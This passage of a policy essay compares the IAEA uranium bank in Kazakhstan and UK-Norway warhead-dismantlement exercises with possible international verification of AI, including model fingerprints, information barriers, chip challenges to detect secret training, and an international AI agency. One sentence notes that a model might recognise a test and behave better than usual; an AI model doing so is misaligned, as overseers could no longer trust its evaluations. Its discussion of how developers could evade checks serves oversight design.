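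Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. For middle powers, this may mean a role in inspection and custody without ownership, as with Kazakhstan's uranium bank and Norway's part in verifying warhead dismantlement.

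## Kazakhstan's uranium bank and Norway's part in verifying warhead dismantlement

Kazakhstan guards 90 tonnes of enriched uranium that it doesn't own and can't use. Norway has helped Britain work out how foreign inspectors could confirm the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead without learning how to build one. Neither country has nuclear weapons. The 1946 plans would have made governments hand over their most dangerous atomic work. Kazakhstan and Norway took on much narrower tasks, which is probably why the owners of the material and the weapons agreed.

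### Why the fuel bank exists

Most countries with nuclear power stations buy their enriched uranium abroad, and some fear that a supplier will cut them off for political reasons. Harvey's *From Theory to Reality* explains that a government can use this fear to justify building its own enrichment plant, which could also serve a bomb programme. A guaranteed reserve of uranium would weaken that justification.

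The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, proposed a uranium bank in 2006. The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million if governments added $100 million. According to Al Bayan, the United States gave $49.5 million, the European Union about $32 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan gave $400,000 and the site. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* reports that the initial pledges were meant to cover running costs until 2036. Nearly two-thirds of the money was American, but the donors have no say in who gets the uranium.

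The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved the bank in December 2010, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019. The stock fills 60 cylinders at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. Up to 4.95% of it is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily, compared with less than 1% of natural uranium and about 90% of the uranium in a typical bomb. The stock is enough for one full load of a typical large reactor, which the IAEA says could power a large city for three years. The buyer would still need a factory to turn the uranium into fuel.

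### What Kazakhstan may and may not do

Kazakhstan's agreement with the IAEA, set out in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016), separates owning the uranium from guarding it. The IAEA owns and controls the uranium, and no Kazakh court or official may search or confiscate it. Kazakh officials and plant staff need the consent of the IAEA's director general to enter the bank, except to inspect its safety, do work the IAEA has hired them for or deal with an emergency. The operator must record those visits and report them to the IAEA, which can also install its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment.

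Kazakhstan has more duties than rights under the agreement. It guards the site, provides a licensed operator, and pays for electricity, heating and staff, while the IAEA pays it one euro a year for storage. It must not obstruct uranium shipments in or out, and it is liable for nuclear accidents at the store. If negotiation fails to settle a dispute, three arbitrators decide it. The agreement took effect in January 2017 and renews automatically every ten years unless one side gives a year's notice.

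Kazakhstan therefore has no legal way to use the uranium as leverage. Its guards could still seize it, but the IAEA would soon know, and Kazakhstan would lose the reputation it hoped to gain as host. Kazakhstan had already given up the nuclear weapons the Soviet Union left on its territory, which helped its case for hosting the bank. World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement* says that such a bank must be in a country that has no nuclear weapons and is fully open to inspectors.

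Transit countries, as well as the host, could block a delivery. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency signed transit agreements with Russia and China. Jawerth reports that the first shipment, from France, took more than four weeks by road, sea and rail through Russia.

### Who can withdraw uranium

A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a power station and it can't get uranium any other way. The country must have an agreement that opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to IAEA inspection. The agency must also have concluded that the country has not diverted declared nuclear material, and its board must have no open question about the inspections there. The director general then decides. The buyer promises to use the uranium only for civilian power and not to enrich it further, but it can keep any enrichment plant it has.

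These terms are mild because the bank's intended users were suspicious of it. Many developing countries feared that a guaranteed supply was the first step towards restricting their own nuclear programmes. At a 2010 conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 countries, rejected attempts to discourage peaceful nuclear work by labelling it sensitive. Sceptical members of the IAEA's board then kept the conditions close to what most countries had already accepted. Harvey argues that this also suited the bank's supporters, because stricter terms would have put off the countries they wanted to reassure.

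Nobody has used the bank. The plant's operator says it has received no request since 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, had predicted this. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, he said that nobody had explained why governments that refused fuel to a law-abiding country would then supply it through the IAEA. The existing stock partly meets his objection, because those governments wouldn't have to supply anything new. The bank may have reassured buyers who never needed it, but that is almost impossible to measure. The bank can't restrain a government that wants an enrichment plant for prestige or to keep open the option of building a bomb.

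The dispute over Iran's uranium shows another limit, which is that even a trustworthy custodian needs the owner's consent. In May 2026 Kazakhstan said it was ready to take Iran's stockpile of about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, IAEA officials told the Financial Times, according to Al Bayan. The existing bank isn't licensed for such material, so Kazakhstan would have needed a separate legal arrangement and a new storage facility. Iran refused to send its uranium abroad. In November its security chief said it "will not remove a single atom", according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

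### What a third state could hold for AI

Ho and colleagues cite the fuel bank as a precedent for their proposed partnership to share advanced models. A country that neither built nor controlled a frontier model could hold several things for others.

| What it holds | What this could achieve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A reserve for countries that lose their supply | The chips go out of date within a few years |
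| A data centre | A protected site for testing models or keeping a service running | The site needs a steady supply of new foreign chips |
| A copy of model weights | A fallback if a supplier cuts off access | The developer keeps its own copy, and thieves gain a second target |
| Test results | A record that nobody can quietly alter | Detailed results could help an attacker |

Hosting a copy of the weights comes closest to serving the fuel bank's purpose. Suppose that in June 2026 Norway had hosted a copy of Claude Fable 5 in a data centre, on the terms under which Kazakhstan hosts the fuel bank. When the US government cut off foreigners' access to the model, an international body could have let hospitals keep using the copy without the weights leaving the building. But the US order also applied to servers abroad, so Anthropic would have had to forbid this use or break the law.

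Britain's "enrichment bond" deals with this problem better than a store of uranium does. Under the bond, which the IAEA's board approved in March 2011, supplier governments promise in advance to grant export licences to any buyer the agency certifies. Harvey points out that no court could punish a government for breaking the promise, but refusing a licence would then look purely political. A similar bond for AI would require Washington to give up some of the power it used in June, so it would want something in return.

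Test results are easier to start with. A developer could deposit a digital fingerprint of every model version that outsiders had tested. The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing a single number in the file changes the code. Nobody can rebuild the model from the code, so the custodian would hold nothing worth stealing. If a model later attacked a hospital, investigators could check whether testers had examined that version. They would still need access to the model that was running, because a dishonest company could supply the fingerprint of a safer one.

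### How Norway and Britain rehearsed a dismantlement

If a nuclear power says it has dismantled a warhead, other countries have good reason to want proof. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars Britain from helping Norway to acquire nuclear weapons and bars Norway from seeking such help. A Norwegian inspector who learned a British warhead's design could put both countries in breach of the treaty. In 2007, scientists from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and several Norwegian research institutes began looking for a way to verify dismantlement without revealing the warhead's design, in what became the UK-Norway Initiative. VERTIC, a London non-profit that specialises in verification, took part as an independent observer.

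Norway and Britain held their first large exercise in Norway in June 2009 and swapped roles for it. Norwegians played the hosts, from an invented nuclear power called Torland, and Britons played inspectors from Luvania, an invented country without nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Because the hosts had no real secrets, everyone could discuss afterwards what the inspectors had seen.

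The exercise relied on managed access, which means that the host lets inspectors into a sensitive site but controls what they see. The two sides agree beforehand where the inspectors may go and what equipment they may use. The host can cover objects, provide escorts and take any photographs itself. In outline, the inspection works like this:

1. The host presents a closed container and says it holds a warhead. The inspectors check it with a radiation detector and fix their own tags and seals to it.
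2. They search the dismantling room for hidden radioactive material and other ways out, then seal or watch the exits.
3. The host's technicians take the container inside and dismantle the weapon out of the inspectors' sight.
4. The technicians bring out the parts in closed containers. The inspectors confirm which one holds the radioactive core and seal it, and check that the others hold no such material.
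5. They search the room again, and return later to check the seals on the stored core.

The inspectors never see the weapon. They infer that the host has dismantled it, because a warhead went in, its core came out separately, and nothing else could have left unnoticed. In December 2010 Britain hosted a second exercise, with Norwegians as inspectors, to study access to a high-security site.

### The information barrier

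The radiation detector itself could reveal secrets, because a full reading of the energies of plutonium's gamma rays can show details of the weapon. The scientists therefore built an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the reading, compares it with a standard both sides have agreed and shows only a green or red light. The 2009 version tested for cobalt. The team designed later versions to recognise weapons-grade plutonium, which contains relatively little plutonium-240.

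Each side also has to trust the device. The host worries that it will store the reading, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green. The team designed it jointly, using simple, cheap parts, so that both sides could understand it and make many copies. The inspectors can then choose one copy at random to use and others to take apart.

Suppose there are ten copies of the device, and the inspectors use one and examine five of the others. If the host has rigged one copy, the inspectors have a 10% chance of using it. If the host has rigged two, the chance that the inspectors use one and miss the other is about 9%, and it keeps falling as the host rigs more. Cheating would therefore succeed at most one time in ten, provided the examination always detects a rigged copy. The host would keep the device used on the real warhead, so nobody else could search it for a stored reading.

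Britain and Norway told the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they had cooperated without spreading weapons secrets. In 2017, the United States and Sweden joined them in a larger exercise at a British air base.

The hardest unsolved problem is confirming, at the first step, that a container holds a real warhead. The inspectors can follow the container and confirm that it holds weapons plutonium, but a host could present a lump of plutonium in a metal case and keep the warhead elsewhere. The exercises also dealt with one mock weapon at a time, and no treaty has yet used the method on an arsenal.

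In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to compare a suspect object with a warhead already known to be genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the object into a set of detectors, each of which the host has secretly preloaded with a count. If a detector behind a genuine warhead would record 300 neutrons, the host preloads it with 700 to bring the total to 1,000. A different object might let through only 250, for a total of 950. Since every detector behind a genuine warhead ends on 1,000, the inspectors learn nothing about the warhead's shape. The inspectors randomly choose which preloaded detectors to use with each object, so a host that preloads them dishonestly risks being caught. The method still requires one warhead that everyone accepts as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors picked from a missile on active duty.

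### What an outsider could check at an AI developer

An AI developer has a similar conflict with its overseers. It wants to protect its model weights and training methods, while an outside tester may want to keep its questions about nerve agents secret. Some AI chips already have a closed area whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. In principle, the model could answer the questions inside that area, and only a score would leave it.

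This would be an information barrier for AI, with similar weaknesses. The tester would need to know that the model inside was the one the company really used, which the deposited fingerprint could help establish. The two sides would also need to agree on a passing score. Unlike the cobalt the Norwegian inspectors measured, a model might recognise the test and behave better than usual.

Checking for secret training is harder. Belfield describes a proposal to send small mathematical challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with something the company hasn't declared. If 2% of the chips were secretly in use, challenging 150 chips at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of those in secret use, whether the data centre had 10,000 chips or 100,000. The auditor would learn that a chip was busy but not what it was computing, and would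 need the company's own usage report to know which chips should have been idle.

A chip's response time can also show roughly where it is. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within two milliseconds can't be more than about 300 kilometres away. A government could use this to check whether a buyer had moved its chips abroad. But neither method would find a data centre that the auditor didn't know about, just as the Norwegian inspectors couldn't have found a warhead that the host never presented.

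Inspectors could visit the largest data centres under managed access. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. With that in mind, Belfield suggests that inspectors might check only a random selection of chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. A company could cover everything else in the room.

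Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of this is ready. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined cheat. Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They conclude that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware but would need years of investment to verify others. Proving what a company trained on its chips, without revealing how, is much harder than counting the chips in a declared data centre, which is probably among the easier tasks.

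Britain and Norway could find out more by repeating the 2009 exercise with AI, and they wouldn't need permission from the United States or China. They agreed in November 2026 to share methods for testing advanced models. A Norwegian team could play the developer and substitute an open-weight model for a secret one, as the earlier team substituted cobalt for plutonium. Britain's AI Security Institute would try to confirm which model was running and how it had scored, while the Norwegians tried to cheat.

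### An atomic agency for AI

Two years before Støre compared his proposed AI body to the IAEA, Belfield worked out a similar idea in more detail. His International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that companies and data centres followed them, and help countries share the benefits of AI. It would grow in stages, from joint testing by national safety institutes to inspections of data centres.

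Belfield answers three objections to the comparison. One is that governments don't agree on the danger of AI as they did on the danger of nuclear energy in 1957. He replies that testing models will supply the missing evidence. He is partly right, but the 2026 test results have not brought the United States and China into a common inspection scheme.

Another objection is that AI is software, which inspectors can't find with a radiation detector. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes huge data centres and a great deal of electricity, which are easy to detect. He accepts that his proposals would lose much of their purpose if better methods cut the computing power needed, or if companies could spread training over many small sites.

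Critics also say that the IAEA has failed, whereas Belfield says most assessments find it remarkably successful. Iran's case supports both views. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency couldn't rule out a diversion because Iran wasn't cooperating. Its board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. The agency could report that it had lost track of the uranium, but it couldn't force Iran to give it access. An AI agency with the same powers could issue a warning, which would be more than any international body can do now, but it couldn't stop a training run.

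The IAEA also treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb, and its inspectors try to detect if that much goes missing. AI has no comparable figure. A limit on training compute is the nearest substitute, but it is imperfect.

Private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspection than it looks. Companies own many nuclear plants, and international inspectors can enter because governments have signed agreements and passed laws requiring the owners to let them in. AI developers have no such duty. If the US government agreed to impose one on its companies, inspectors would have only a handful of developers to visit.

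Time may be a bigger problem. The fuel bank took 13 years from proposal to first delivery, and Belfield notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came 13 years after the agency was founded. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with a more capable version within about three months. An AI agency would need experts who could change its tests and thresholds without waiting for a new treaty, and governments rarely give an international body that much freedom.

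### The missing bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they could share in peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Many countries think the five have done too little to keep that promise, but nearly every state has joined the treaty.

Belfield admits that critics may see his Secure Chips Agreement, which would tie chip exports to safety rules, as unfairly letting only some countries have a dangerous technology. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips, might resent it. He also expects his agency to consist at first of American allies without China, partly because of fears of Chinese spying. It would then inspect some of the leading developers but not their main rivals.

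Countries without frontier AI have less to bargain with than countries without nuclear weapons had in 1968. Sweden could have built nuclear weapons, so the nuclear powers valued its promise not to. Kenya can't win concessions by promising not to train a frontier model, because nobody expects it to train one. Norway could offer electricity and a protected site, the Netherlands tighter control of chip-making machines, and the European Union easier access to its market for companies that passed inspection.

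A limited exchange might start from those offers. Middle powers could help keep chips and stolen weights away from criminals. In return, the United States and China would let outsiders test their models through an information barrier and promise not to cut off countries that followed the rules. Each part resembles something nuclear negotiators have already designed or rehearsed. But neither superpower has agreed to inspections, and the fuel bank and the warhead exercises both began with an owner willing to take part.
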